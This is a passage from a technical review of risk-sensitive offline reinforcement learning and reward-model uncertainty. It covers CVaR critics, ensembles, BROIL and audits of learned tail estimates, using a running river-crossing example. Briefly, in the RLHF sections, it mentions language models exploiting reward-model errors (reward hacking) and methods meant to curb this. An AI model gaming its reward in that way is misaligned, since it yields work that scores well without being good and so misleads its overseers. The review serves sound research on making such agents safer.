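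Offline, the agent can't correct this mistake with new experience, so it needs some form of aversion to ignorance even if its objective is only the average return. The aversion may rule out good actions, but it doesn't lose the agent any information, because the data is fixed. Few methods combine aversion to ignorance with aversion to random outcomes. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) lists only four earlier ones, including the three below.

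### Staying close to the data

The first was the offline risk-averse actor-critic (O-RAAC), which Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021) introduced in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*. To handle aleatoric uncertainty, a distributional critic learns the return distribution, and the policy maximises the CVaR of that distribution. To handle epistemic uncertainty, O-RAAC keeps the policy near the data with a generative network that learns to imitate the recorded actions. The policy starts from an action this network proposes and adds a small adjustment, trained to improve the CVaR.

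They tested it on recorded data from three simulated robots, with random penalties added for risky behaviour. The half-cheetah robot, for example, received a penalty of 70 with probability 10% at each step in which it ran too fast. The table shows the CVaR at α = 0.1 on the medium-quality datasets:

| Method | Half-cheetah | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded behaviour | 9 | −56 | 674 |
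| Imitation only | 10 | −84 | 727 |
| CVaR without imitation | −55 | 55 | 71 |
| O-RAAC | 214 | 751 | 1,416 |

Policies trained to maximise CVaR without imitation usually performed much worse than the behaviour that produced the data. Applying a risk measure to the return distribution therefore didn't prevent the critic's errors on unfamiliar actions, which is expected if the distribution doesn't reflect missing data.

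Armengol Urpí and colleagues report that most of the recorded behaviour lay in the risky region, so the data contained many penalties. The experiment is good evidence that O-RAAC can learn an aleatoric tail from plentiful data, but it doesn't test how O-RAAC handles a tail that is missing from the data. Imitation limits which actions the policy considers, but it doesn't change the critic's estimates for those actions. If the data contain 50 clean crossings of the ford, the imitation network will propose crossing, and the critic will still estimate a CVaR of +1.

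### Lowering every quantile

Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021), in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, change the estimates themselves. Their algorithm, CODAC, adds a penalty to the critic's loss that pushes down the return quantiles of actions that are rare in the data. They prove that in a finite problem each update lowers every quantile of a given state and action by the same amount:

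new quantile at level τ = target quantile at level τ − c(s, a)

The reduction c(s, a) is larger for actions that the data cover less well, and it accumulates through bootstrapping. If c were 1 everywhere and the discount factor were 0.9, every quantile would end up 10 lower.

Ma and colleagues prove that the resulting quantiles are lower bounds on the true ones, under assumptions that include smooth return distributions and some data for every action in each recorded state. The bound holds for every quantile, so it also holds for the mean and the CVaR at any level.

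A lower tail estimate is not necessarily more accurate, however, because the penalty shifts the whole distribution without changing its shape. After 50 clean crossings, a fitted critic puts every quantile for the ford at +1. With c = 20.2, the CVaR at α = 0.05 would be correct at −19.2, but the mean and the median would also be −19.2, against true values of −0.01 and +1. Moving the lowest quantile to its true value of −100 would require c = 101, and the critic would then predict a return of −100 with certainty.

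The penalty might also be small in this case, because it targets actions that are rare compared with the others recorded in the same state. If the robot crossed every time it reached the ford, crossing is not rare there, whether the data contain 50 crossings or 5,000.

Because the whole distribution moves together, CODAC's penalty should offer little advantage over an ordinary penalty on the mean when the objective is the average return. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) tested this on factory scheduling by replacing a mean penalty with CODAC's and keeping everything else the same. The average gap to the reference schedules grew by 1.59% with the best setting, and the strongest penalty made training unstable. The test did not cover risk-averse objectives, for which Ma and colleagues designed the method. In their experiments on two robot navigation tasks, CODAC learned risk-averse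 routes from data collected by a risk-neutral agent, and none of the methods they compared it with did.

### One risk measure for both

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, argue that a risk-averse agent needs no separate protection against unfamiliar actions. If an ensemble of models represents the agent's ignorance, unfamiliar actions have widely varying predicted outcomes, and a risk measure will avoid them for the same reason that it avoids gambles. Their algorithm, 1R2R, works as follows:

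1. Train an ensemble of neural networks on the data. Each network predicts a normal distribution over the next state and reward.
2. Start from a recorded state and let the current policy choose an action.
3. Draw m possible next states from the pooled predictions of the ensemble.
4. Estimate the value of each one, and pick the next state at random from the worst α share. (This is the CVaR version.)
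5. Add the resulting transition to a synthetic dataset, and repeat from the new state for a few steps.
6. Train the policy and an ordinary critic on a mixture of real and synthetic data.

The critic estimates only a mean, but it does so under probabilities that make bad outcomes more likely than the models predict. That mean equals a risk-averse value under the original probabilities, though only approximately when real data is mixed in. In one illustration, the action with the highest expected value lies outside the data. Under CVaR at α = 0.1, the agent chooses an action inside the data, and it also avoids the recorded action with the highest mean because that action's outcomes vary too much.

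Steps 3 and 4 amount to mixture risk at each step. Rigter and colleagues show that in a simple case with normal distributions, the penalty depends only on the total variance, so the agent does not distinguish randomness from disagreement between the models.

With few candidate states, the CVaR estimate is too optimistic on average. If the pooled models give the shortcut a 10% chance of a fall, the exact CVaR at α = 0.2 is −5. With only ten candidates, all ten are safe 35% of the time, and the average estimate is about −3.7. The bias disappears as the number of candidates, m, grows.

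A bigger limitation is the normal distribution in step 1. Suppose a model predicted the ford's return directly and had learned its mean of −0.01 and standard deviation of 10 perfectly:

| Level α | True CVaR | CVaR from the normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −9.1 | −17.6 |
| 0.05 | −19.2 | −20.7 |
| 0.01 | −100 | −26.8 |

The estimate at α = 0.05 is close only by luck, since it is too low at 0.1 and much too high at 0.01. Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation does not suit environments whose outcome distributions have several peaks. After 50 crossings without incident, models trained on that data would agree that the ford is safe, as would the critics in an ensemble.

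1R2R pools the models and applies CVaR at every step, so its level α doesn't correspond to any particular share of worst episodes.

### Results on deterministic and stochastic tasks

The deterministic tasks were 12 standard datasets from simulated robots, and the objective was the average return. Since these environments have no randomness, any benefit from risk aversion comes from avoiding epistemic uncertainty. 1R2R outperformed most of the nine or so established methods. When Rigter and colleagues removed the risk measure, or replaced the ensemble with a single model, training diverged on several datasets. This is strong evidence that avoiding epistemic uncertainty can protect against unfamiliar actions. However, 1R2R scored lower than CODAC on the medium-quality walker data, 64 to 84.

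Two of the stochastic tasks were exchanging currency at a fluctuating rate and treating simulated HIV patients. The table shows the CVaR of the total return at α = 0.1, with the mean in brackets. RAMBO, an earlier method by the same three researchers, trains its model to be pessimistic about unfamiliar actions but is neutral towards random outcomes.

| Method | Currency exchange | HIV treatment |
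|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 64.0 (78.8) | 53.9 (73.5) |
| 1R2R without the risk measure | 31.4 (99.7) | 41.2 (56.7) |
| 1R2R with a single model | 61.3 (80.1) | 47.3 (64.3) |
| RAMBO | 28.7 (99.6) | 52.5 (73.3) |
| CODAC | 67.6 (74.0) | 26.7 (59.9) |
| O-RAAC | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.5 (6.6) |

Different kinds of caution helped in the two tasks. In currency exchange, aversion to randomness doubled the CVaR and the ensemble added little, perhaps because the data came from a random policy that had tried many actions. In HIV treatment, RAMBO, which has no aversion to randomness, did almost as well as 1R2R. Neither task shows that an agent needs both kinds of caution, although 1R2R was the only method near the top on both tasks.

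The remaining tests added random pushes to the hopper and walker robots. 1R2R had a higher CVaR than O-RAAC on all 12 datasets and beat CODAC on nine. But on data that mixed medium and expert behaviour, some risk-neutral methods did better than 1R2R in the worst cases. With strong pushes, the walker's CVaR was 10.8 for 1R2R and 60.2 for TD3+BC, which keeps its policy close to the recorded actions. Rigter and colleagues suggest that model-based methods perform less well on data from a mixture of behaviours.

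All these scores measure the policy's performance in its worst episodes, not whether the agent predicted them correctly. A policy can have a good worst case because its tail estimates are accurate, or because they are too low for actions it should avoid. Rigter and colleagues also chose 1R2R's risk level and the length of its simulated runs by testing policies in the real environment, and tuned most of the competing methods the same way. A robot limited to recorded data could not be tuned this way.

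## Ignorance about a learned reward or cost function

An offline agent learns from recorded rewards, but for many tasks nobody can measure the reward or write it as a formula. Engineers then often train a reward model, a network that predicts the reward from demonstrations or human judgements. If the model is wrong about a rare state, the critic treats the wrong prediction as the true reward.

### A wrong reward reaches every quantile

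Suppose people have rated thousands of the robot's ordinary crossings of the ford, but never one in which the current swept it away. The reward model correctly scores an ordinary crossing at +1, but it scores a disaster at 0 instead of −100. The ford's CVaR at α = 0.05 is then

(0.01 × 0 + 0.04 × 1) / 0.05 = 0.8

instead of −19.2.

The robot counts disasters correctly but assigns them the wrong cost, so more crossings only make it more confident in the wrong CVaR. With a uniform prior on the disaster rate, 5 disasters in 500 crossings give an estimated CVaR of 0.76 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and 50 disasters in 5,000 crossings give 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.03.

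Ten critics trained on this reward model would also agree on about 0.8, even with bootstrap resampling and fixed random networks, because the crossings are plentiful and all have the same scores. Aversion to ignorance about the environment does not help either, because in the worst possible river, where every crossing ends in disaster, the expected return is now 0 instead of −100.

The spread does not reveal an error in the reward because the critic's training step adds the same reward to every bootstrapped target. Scoring a disaster 100 points too high therefore raises all the targets by 100 without changing their spread.

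A reward model is only one of many that fit the data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that reward models with identical configurations gave widely varying scores.

### CVaR over possible reward functions

An agent can instead keep many reward functions that are consistent with the evidence. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, do this for agents that learn from demonstrations without access to the reward. Their method, BROIL, takes a sample of reward functions from a prior or posterior and finds the policy π that maximises

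λ E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[ψ(π, R)]

Here R is the unknown reward function, and ψ measures how well the policy performs under it, for example by its expected return. The objective is Lobo and colleagues' soft-robust objective with reward functions in place of environments, except that λ is now the weight on the mean, so λ = 0 is the most cautious setting.

If the transition probabilities are known, this problem is easier than its counterpart with unknown transitions. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the discounted number of visits times the reward. Changing the reward function does not change the visits, so Brown and colleagues can write the problem as a linear programme, which is solvable in polynomial time.

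Suppose the robot knows that the disaster rate is 1%, and gives probability 0.9 to a disaster reward of 0 and 0.1 to −100. At α = 0.05 the ford's values are:

| Objective | Value of crossing |
|---|---|
| Mean over reward functions (BROIL, λ = 1) | 0.89 |
| CVaR of the expected return (BROIL, λ = 0) | −0.01 |
| Averaged or mixture risk | −1.2 |
| Nested risk | −19.2 |

Even at λ = 0, BROIL rates the ford only slightly below a bridge that always returns 0, because it ignores the randomness of each crossing. Objectives averse only to ignorance of the environment ignore it too. At λ = 0.5 the ford scores 0.44, and the robot takes the ford. More crossings would not change any of these values, since the uncertainty is about how bad a disaster is, which a single reliable human judgement of a disaster could resolve.

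Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL on a problem in which a factory must decide when to replace machine parts. The cost of doing nothing was low on average but could be very high. With 2,000 sampled reward functions, the risk-neutral policy never replaced anything. The most cautious policy, which considered the worst 1% of reward functions, always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes did so earlier. Policies with intermediate values of λ had slightly lower expected return but a much better CVaR.

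In a second test, a demonstrator crossed only white squares of a grid, which left the cost of red squares unclear. When ψ was the expected return, BROIL's most cautious policy took a short cut through one red square, because white squares might also be costly and the short cut crossed fewer of them. When ψ was the margin over the demonstrator's return, the most cautious policy avoided red squares, because the demonstrator had also incurred the cost of white squares. Both versions outperformed a risk-neutral method and a worst-case method. However, every policy was scored on the posterior that BROIL optimised, so the comparison does not test whether that posterior was right.

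*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to continuous actions and unknown transitions. Its algorithm, PG-BROIL, runs the current policy and scores each run under every sampled reward function, which takes more computation but no extra runs. It then averages the policy gradients, giving each reward function in the worst α fraction a weight of λ + (1 − λ)/α and the others a weight of λ. With α = 0.05 and λ = 0.8, the weights are 4.8 and 0.8.

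One of their experiments directly tests a state missing from the data. A simulated robot arm had to reach a target, sometimes with a region of unknown value in the way. It learned from five comparisons between demonstrations, none of which entered that region. In the posterior, the region's reward weight ranged from −1 to +1. The table shows the average number of steps, out of 200, that the arm spent in each place:

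| Reward function the policy optimises | Unknown region | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely one | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Average one | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| Mean and worst 10% (PG-BROIL, λ = 0.15) | 1.7 | 102.0 |

The results came from three training runs and varied widely between episodes, but they show that a posterior over rewards can protect an agent where the demonstrations contain no information. The method worked because the designers gave the reward function a separate input for the unknown region. If the robot's reward model had no input that distinguished being swept away from an ordinary crossing, every reward function in the posterior would give the two the same score.

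Aversion to random outcomes did not have the same effect. In a rubbish-collection task, PG-BROIL collected 8.4 pieces per episode, while RAIL, which applies CVaR across runs under a single learned reward function, collected 1.1. This gap may somewhat overstate PG-BROIL's advantage, since Javed and colleagues report its result for the best λ. They also found that training could become unstable for λ near 0. In a navigation task, λ = 0 gave both a lower mean and a lower CVaR than λ = 0.2.

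### Disagreeing raters and missing judgements

Language models also train on learned rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two responses to a prompt, a reward model learns scores that predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce high-scoring responses. The usual Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a rater prefers a response with score r to one with score r′ as

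1 / (1 + e^−(r − r′))

A prediction of 50% can mean two things. If the scores are known to be equal, raters will keep disagreeing however many of them compare the responses. If the score difference is equally likely to be 4 or −4, about 98% of raters would agree, but it is uncertain which response they would choose.

*RewardUQ* (2026) explains that whether uncertainty about a reward is epistemic or aleatoric depends on the statistical model. In the standard model, each response has one fixed reward and all the aleatoric uncertainty is in the raters' choices, so any uncertainty about the reward itself is epistemic. Other reward models treat the reward as normally distributed and learn its variance, which is aleatoric. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) makes the same distinction and represents the reward model's ignorance with a posterior over the network's weights.

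*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating epistemic uncertainty, including ensembles, dropout and a Bayesian final layer. None was consistently best, and the size of the network and its starting weights mattered most. Ensembles can overstate uncertainty because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. If one network scores two responses at 3 and 4 and another scores them at 13 and 14, they predict the same choices, but the standard deviation of their scores for each response is about 7. The training loss therefore has to pull scores towards a common centre. The evaluation used RewardBench, a general benchmark, so it does not show how the estimates behave on rare inputs or during reinforcement learning.

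Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, tested a reward model, PURM, on both noisy labels and unfamiliar inputs. PURM outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each response, and measures uncertainty by how much the response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses. In the aleatoric test, they reversed a share of the training labels. PURM's uncertainty rose as the share approached one half and fell beyond it, as it should. In the epistemic test, its uncertainty was higher on unfamiliar mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese data than on ordinary chat. An ensemble of five reward models gave similar uncertainty for all these kinds of data.

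The ensemble's result on unfamiliar data is a real failure, but its disagreement was never supposed to follow label noise. PURM, on the other hand, produces one number for both kinds of uncertainty, so a high value does not show whether more labels would help. The number also depends on the scores. For two distributions with equal standard deviations s, the overlap is

exp(−(difference in means)² / 8s²)

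which is 1 if the means are equal and about 0.14 if they are four standard deviations apart. A response with a confident but wrongly extreme score would therefore look certain. That is a dangerous gap in a penalty meant to stop a language model from exploiting errors in its reward model, although PURM did achieve a higher peak win rate than the alternatives in RLHF.

If half the raters score a response at 0 and half at −100, a normal distribution fitted to their scores centres on −50, which no rater chose. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) instead uses a network that turns random noise into reward samples, so its output can have several peaks. In a comparison with repeated human ratings, the output had more peaks when raters disagreed more, which supports reading its spread as aleatoric. Drawing more samples shows more precisely what the network has learned, but it adds no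 information about responses unlike those in the training data.

An estimate can also keep the two uncertainties separate. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) does this for a language model judge that stands in for human experts. The method starts with a Dirichlet distribution centred on the judge's prediction of how the experts will answer. The distribution's starting weight measures how far to trust that prediction, and each expert label adds 1 to the weight. If the judge predicts an even split between two answers and its prediction counts as two labels, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, of which 0.28 is epistemic. After 98 expert labels that split evenly, the total is still 1 bit, but the epistemic part has fallen below 0.01.

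Lail tested the split on 500 three-sided dice with known biases. The judge received descriptions of the dice that ranged from uninformative to nearly complete. The epistemic estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the true error and 0.08 with the true randomness. The judge's stated confidence was unreliable, averaging 91 out of 100 when the judge had no useful information and 15 when it had the most.

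On 3,113 language questions with 100 human answers each, choosing questions to label by estimated epistemic uncertainty reduced error by 15.0 units, compared with 8.2 for choosing by total uncertainty and 14.3 for choosing the questions with the fewest labels. The fitted trust in the judge was nearly the same for every question, so the experiment mainly tested the effect of the label count. It did not test whether the method detects questions unfamiliar to the judge, and Lail knows of no public dataset suitable for that.

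### Training on an uncertain reward

Once a reward model outputs a distribution, the training algorithm still needs a single number. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive

−β log E[e^(−r/β)]

where a smaller β means more caution. This is the certainty equivalent of an exponential utility, the same form that Eriksson and Dimitrakakis apply to environments. It approaches the mean for large β and the lowest possible reward as β approaches 0. For normally distributed rewards, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, a penalty already common in RLHF.

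Suppose nine of ten reward models score the robot's disaster at 0 and one scores it at −100:

| β | Exact value | Mean minus variance/2β |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −15.9 | −14.5 |
| 20 | −55.1 | −32.5 |
| 2 | −95.4 | −235 |

At β = 2, the variance penalty gives a value far below any of the ten scores. If all ten models score the disaster at 0, both formulas give 0 for every β. Hahami and colleagues therefore warn that the penalty helps only if the variance tracks epistemic uncertainty.

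*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) combines disagreement between value networks with variability between annotators. The method kept safety violations near zero with 10% to 30% noise in the annotations, but this experiment did not test missing judgements. If the value networks share a reward model, their disagreement cannot be used to detect that model's errors.

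A distributional critic can be combined with a learned reward model. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns random rewards, for example from noisy human judgements, and then optimises the CVaR of the return. The critic can learn how much people disagree, but if the learned reward distribution puts all its probability on 0 for a disaster, the tail of the return distribution will still be wrong.

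In language-model training, the critic usually receives one number from the reward model. *DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) uses a critic with three sets of 200 quantiles and adds the same reward to every quantile. *DFPO* (2026) does this too and describes the spread of the quantiles as aleatoric uncertainty in the environment. But adding a word to a text has a fully predictable result, so the randomness comes mainly from the language model's choice of words. DVPO's three sets of quantiles might have differed where data were scarce, but the algorithm averages them and penalises differences between them.

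Zhu and colleagues trained on noisy rewards, some based on a majority vote among the model's own answers. After training on science questions, DVPO averaged 39.6% across seven science and mathematics benchmarks, against 37.7% for the best alternative. Some of these benchmarks were outside the training domain, but the scores measure correct answers, not the accuracy of the critic's tail.

One term in DVPO's loss may even make that tail less accurate. It penalises the critic when the critic's lowest 10% of quantiles are more spread out than the training target's. At the ford, each crossing ends the episode, so the target's quantiles are either all +1 or all −100. The term therefore pushes the critic's twenty lowest quantiles towards a single value, but two of them should be −100 and the other eighteen +1, even with a correct reward model.

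## Checking learned risk estimates against the environment

Low crash counts, such as those of SENTINEL and RACER, do not show that a critic's CVaR estimates are accurate. A critic that gave every river crossing a CVaR of −100 would also keep the robot safe, although that estimate is about 81 too low for the ford.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes how the public often judges forecasts only after a disaster, which makes always predicting calamity a worthwhile strategy. Crash counts have the same bias, because they include the dangers an agent failed to avoid but not the safe routes it refused to take.

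Crashes also become hard to count as agents improve. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, point out that showing a failure rate is below ε takes at least 1/ε test runs. After training on 300,000 episodes, their simulated humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. They trained a network on data from earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often, to predict which starting positions are dangerous, and this let them find failures about 3,100 times faster. The method would not help at the ford, because the crossings that end in disaster start just like the others.

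### What a tail test has to measure

A direct test compares the critic's predictions with the returns that follow. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) runs this test on a walking robot's safety critic, separately from evaluating the robot's performance. The critic's mean prediction had a rank correlation of 0.773 with the observed safety returns. This shows that the critic ordered states well, but it does not show that the tail of its predicted return distribution had the right values.

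A good overall fit does not guarantee a good tail either. The Wasserstein distance between two return distributions is the average gap between their quantiles. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) states the standard bound

|CVaR_α(P) − CVaR_α(Q)| ≤ W₁(P, Q) / α

where W₁ is the Wasserstein distance. The ford reaches this bound exactly. A critic that puts all its probability on +1 is wrong by 101 on 1% of the quantiles, so the distance is only 1.01. At α = 0.05, however, its CVaR is wrong by 20.2, which is twenty times as much.

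Forecasters usually compare predictions with a proper scoring rule, a score that is best on average when the prediction is the true distribution. Under one common rule, the continuous ranked probability score, leaving out the ford's disasters worsens the average score by about 0.01, roughly as much as predicting 1.01 instead of 1 for an ordinary crossing. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail.

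Allen and colleagues propose checking separately how often extreme outcomes occur and how severe they are. Suppose the ford's true risk is a 1% chance of −100. A critic that estimates a 0.01% chance of −100 has the severity right but the frequency wrong, and its CVaR at α = 0.05 is +0.8. A critic that estimates a 1% chance of −60 has the frequency right but the severity wrong, and its CVaR is −11.2. Allen and colleagues also describe a forecaster whose errors in opposite directions cancel, so that it passes a standard calibration check although every forecast is wrong. Tests should therefore cover individual states as well as averages.

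This takes many runs from each state. The true CVaR at α = 0.05 is −19.2, and its estimate has a standard error of about 4.5 with 2,000 crossings of the ford and about 28 with 50. If the robot cannot repeat a situation this often, its designers can estimate the CVaR from recorded runs, giving more weight to those that the new policy would make more likely. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) proves that, for large samples, no method can converge at a faster rate than this estimate.

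### The excess Wasserstein gap

Situations are easy to repeat in a simulator, and Hari Prasad used this in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* to audit three kinds of distributional critic: a quantile critic (QR-DQN), a categorical critic (C51) and an implicit quantile network (IQN). He trained them on the MinAtar versions of Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix, with five runs per game for QR-DQN and three for each of the others, 33 in all.

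The audit looks for states where a critic predicts a trade-off between risk and reward. It takes the two actions with the highest estimated means and computes the excess Wasserstein gap,

Δ = W₁(Z₁, Z₂) − |mean of Z₁ − mean of Z₂|

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the two return distributions. Suppose one action always returns 4 and the other returns 0 or 10 with equal probability. The Wasserstein distance is (4 + 6)/2 = 5 and the means differ by 1, so the excess gap is 4. If the second action instead returned 5 or 11, both numbers would be 4 and the gap would be zero. The second action would then be better at every quantile, so cautious and risk-neutral agents would both choose it. Prasad proves that the gap is zero exactly when one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile.

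In each run, Prasad collected 2,000 states from the trained agent's play and ranked them by the predicted gap. He tested 49 of them, including 14 from the top 2%. For each state and each of the two actions, he restarted the game 2,000 times from stored copies, took the action and then followed the agent's usual policy. He calculated the true gap from the resulting returns.

Rollouts confirm a predicted trade-off if the gap measured in them is larger than the gap between two halves of the rollouts for a single action, which can only be noise. They refute the prediction if the predicted gap is larger than the 97.5th percentile of the gaps obtained by resampling the rollouts. Both tests correct for the number of states examined. Some predictions are neither confirmed nor refuted, usually because the predicted gap is small.

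Two earlier versions of the audit gave convincing but wrong results. In one, copying the game also copied its random number generator, so every restart replayed the same future and all the predicted risk looked false. The other used a small fixed threshold and confirmed two-thirds of the predictions, but only because of sampling noise. Two samples from the same distribution always differ a little, and in one Breakout state with highly variable returns, two samples of 200 gave an average gap of about 0.07 although the true gap was zero.

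### Predicted trade-offs that do not exist

The table shows the share of predictions in the top 2% that the rollouts refuted:

| Critic | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| Categorical | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| Implicit quantile | 64% | 79% | 40% |

The rollouts refuted 5% to 20% of the predictions in the rest of the ranking. They confirmed no trade-off in any of the 1,617 states, although the test could typically detect gaps above about 0.07. The correlation between predicted and true gaps was between −0.11 and 0.08 for every critic and game.

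Some of the clearest errors came from Breakout states where the agent had already lost the ball. All 2,000 futures gave the same return, but the critic predicted a gap of up to 0.44. These states made up a fifth of the quantile critic's top Breakout predictions.

Prasad also shuffled the quantile critic's predictions among the states it had been tested on and repeated the test. The rollouts refuted 79% of the top predictions before shuffling and 81% after, so the critic had matched its strongest predictions to states no better than chance. This result and the near-zero correlations were almost inevitable, because the rollouts found no real trade-off in any of these states. The audit is strong evidence that the critics predicted risks that did not exist, but tests on these games cannot show whether the critics would have detected real ones.

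A control experiment partly answers that question. In a ten-step corridor, the agent chooses at each step between a certain reward of 0.5 and a coin toss that pays 0.5 + g or 0.5 − g. The agent can see g, which ranges from 0 to 2. Both actions have the same mean, so the true gap is g. The audit confirmed 143 of 147 trade-offs (97%), and the other four were in states with g = 0, where there was no real trade-off. The predicted and true gaps correlated at 0.92. When Prasad reduced the largest g to 0.4, the audit still confirmed at least 96% of the real trade-offs.

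The control shows that the audit can detect real risk and that a quantile critic can learn it. But the learning conditions were easy. Each gamble was a fair coin toss whose size the agent could observe, and the 500,000 training steps gave it about 50,000 trips along the corridor. Learning the risk of a disaster with a 1% probability from only a few occurrences is much harder.

### Choosing actions by learned CVaR

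A wrong distribution can still lead to a good choice, so Prasad also tested decisions. He took states from the top 2% in which the true CVaRs of the two actions clearly differed, and checked how often the critic's CVaR picked the safer one. For comparison, he checked how often the action with the higher estimated mean was safer. At α = 0.1 the results were:

| Critic and game | States | CVaR choice was safer | Higher-mean choice was safer |
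|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile, Breakout | 27 | 81% | 44% |
| Quantile, Seaquest | 35 | 34% | 63% |
| Quantile, Asterix | 27 | 52% | 48% |
| Categorical, Breakout | 17 | 65% | 71% |
| Categorical, Seaquest | 18 | 28% | 56% |
| Categorical, Asterix | 14 | 36% | 57% |

In Breakout, choosing actions by the quantile critic's CVaR estimate fell short of the best available CVaR by an average of 0.20, compared with 1.36 when choosing by the mean. In Seaquest, the average shortfall was 0.65 using CVaR and 0.30 using the mean. Prasad found no rule for predicting which of these cases would apply.

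The samples are small. In Seaquest, the critic chose correctly in 12 of 35 states, and these states are not independent because several came from each trained agent. The table is good evidence that learned CVaR can be unreliable, but weaker evidence that it is systematically worse than chance in any one game.

More training did not make the quantile critic's top predictions more accurate. In Breakout, the rollouts refuted 81% of them after 500,000 steps and 83% after three million, while the score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. Across all 33 runs, the refutation rate was unrelated to the score. The errors also differed between runs. Four other quantile critics trained on the same game typically reproduced only about 4% of a top prediction's size.

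### Attempted repairs

Prasad tried three repairs, one of which was to train the quantile critic to maximise CVaR at α = 0.25 instead of the mean. The agents scored well, but the rollouts refuted 88% to 98% of their top predictions and confirmed no trade-offs.

With an ensemble of five quantile critics trained on the same stored experience, the refutation rate fell from 95% for a single critic to 81% in Breakout, from 100% to 98% in Seaquest and from 95% to 57% in Asterix. The audit also confirmed eight trade-offs in Breakout but none in the other games.

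The third was to recalibrate the predictions by fitting an increasing function that converts predicted gaps into true ones. This worked almost perfectly in the corridor. In the games, the only recalibration that reduced the refutation rate shrank the top predictions to between 12% and 22% of their original size, and the recalibrated predictions no longer included any real trade-off. Prasad concludes that the learned spread contained no usable information about the true risk. But predicting no trade-offs was nearly correct in these games, so the result does not show that recalibration would fail in a game with real trade-offs.

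The ensemble test provides little evidence about the mixture and nested objectives, because Prasad averaged the critics' distributions quantile by quantile. *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns against confusing this operation with pooling. If one critic puts all its probability on 10 and another on −20, averaging their quantiles gives a return of −5 with certainty, which neither critic predicts. Pooling gives an equal chance of 10 and −20, and *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Ensembles* (2020) notes that pooling preserves such separate peaks. At α = 0.5, the CVaR is −5 after averaging and −20 after pooling. Averaging discards the critics' disagreement, which might have been informative here because critics from separate runs made such different errors.

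Mixture and nested risk would also need a different test. With the Beta(1, 99) prior, the robot's mixture risk for the ford after 50 clean crossings is −12.5, while the true CVaR is −19.2. The audit would count this as an error, although it is correct given the robot's prior and experience. A fair test would simulate many fords with disaster rates drawn from the prior and keep those where the first 50 crossings were clean. The worst 5% of later crossings, pooled across these fords, should average −12.5. The nested risk should match the average CVaR of the worst 5% of these fords, which is −52.

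The audit also does not test for disasters missing from the data. It takes its states from the trained agent's own play, which rarely includes unfamiliar ones, and concentrates on those where the critic predicts a large gap. Compared with a bridge that always returns 0, the ford has a true gap of 1.98, but a critic fitted to clean crossings predicts a gap of zero. The ford would therefore rank at the bottom, in the half of the states from which the audit draws only seven per run. If it were drawn, 2,000 restarts would reveal the danger, but they would have only about a 2% chance of producing even one disaster as rare as the humanoid's falls.

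### What quantile learning converges to

Even with unlimited data, a quantile critic generally converges to a fixed point that differs from the true return distribution. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that a finite set of quantiles at the next state does not contain enough information to calculate the current state's quantiles exactly. Each update therefore introduces a small error, and bootstrapping passes it on.

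Rowland and colleagues give an example with two states, one with a reward of 2 per step and the other −1, and a discount factor of 0.9. The highest possible return is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, but reaching it requires staying in the better state forever, which has probability zero. A critic with two quantiles still puts half its probability on 20 in the better state, because the upper quantile's training target is computed from that same quantile, so it settles where θ = 2 + 0.9θ. With 100 quantiles the overall fit is very close, but one quantile is still at 20.

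The same loop can form at the bottom of the distribution and affect a cautious agent. If the worse state leads back to itself more than half the time, its lowest quantile settles at −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, no matter how many quantiles the critic has. In a critic with 200 quantiles, the CVaR estimate at α = 0.05 averages the lowest 10, so that value has a tenth of the weight.

Rowland and colleagues prove that the Wasserstein distance between the fixed point and the true distribution is at most

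(V_max − V_min) / (2m(1 − γ))

where V_max and V_min are the highest and lowest possible returns and m is the number of quantiles. In the example, the returns lie between −10 and 20, so 100 quantiles give a bound of 1.5. The CVaR at α = 0.05 could then be wrong by up to 1.5/0.05 = 30, which is the entire range of returns, so the bound guarantees nothing about the tail. Cheng and colleagues use a stronger result, in which the error at every quantile vanishes as m grows, but it requires rewards with a smooth probability density. The ford's two possible outcomes do not meet this condition.

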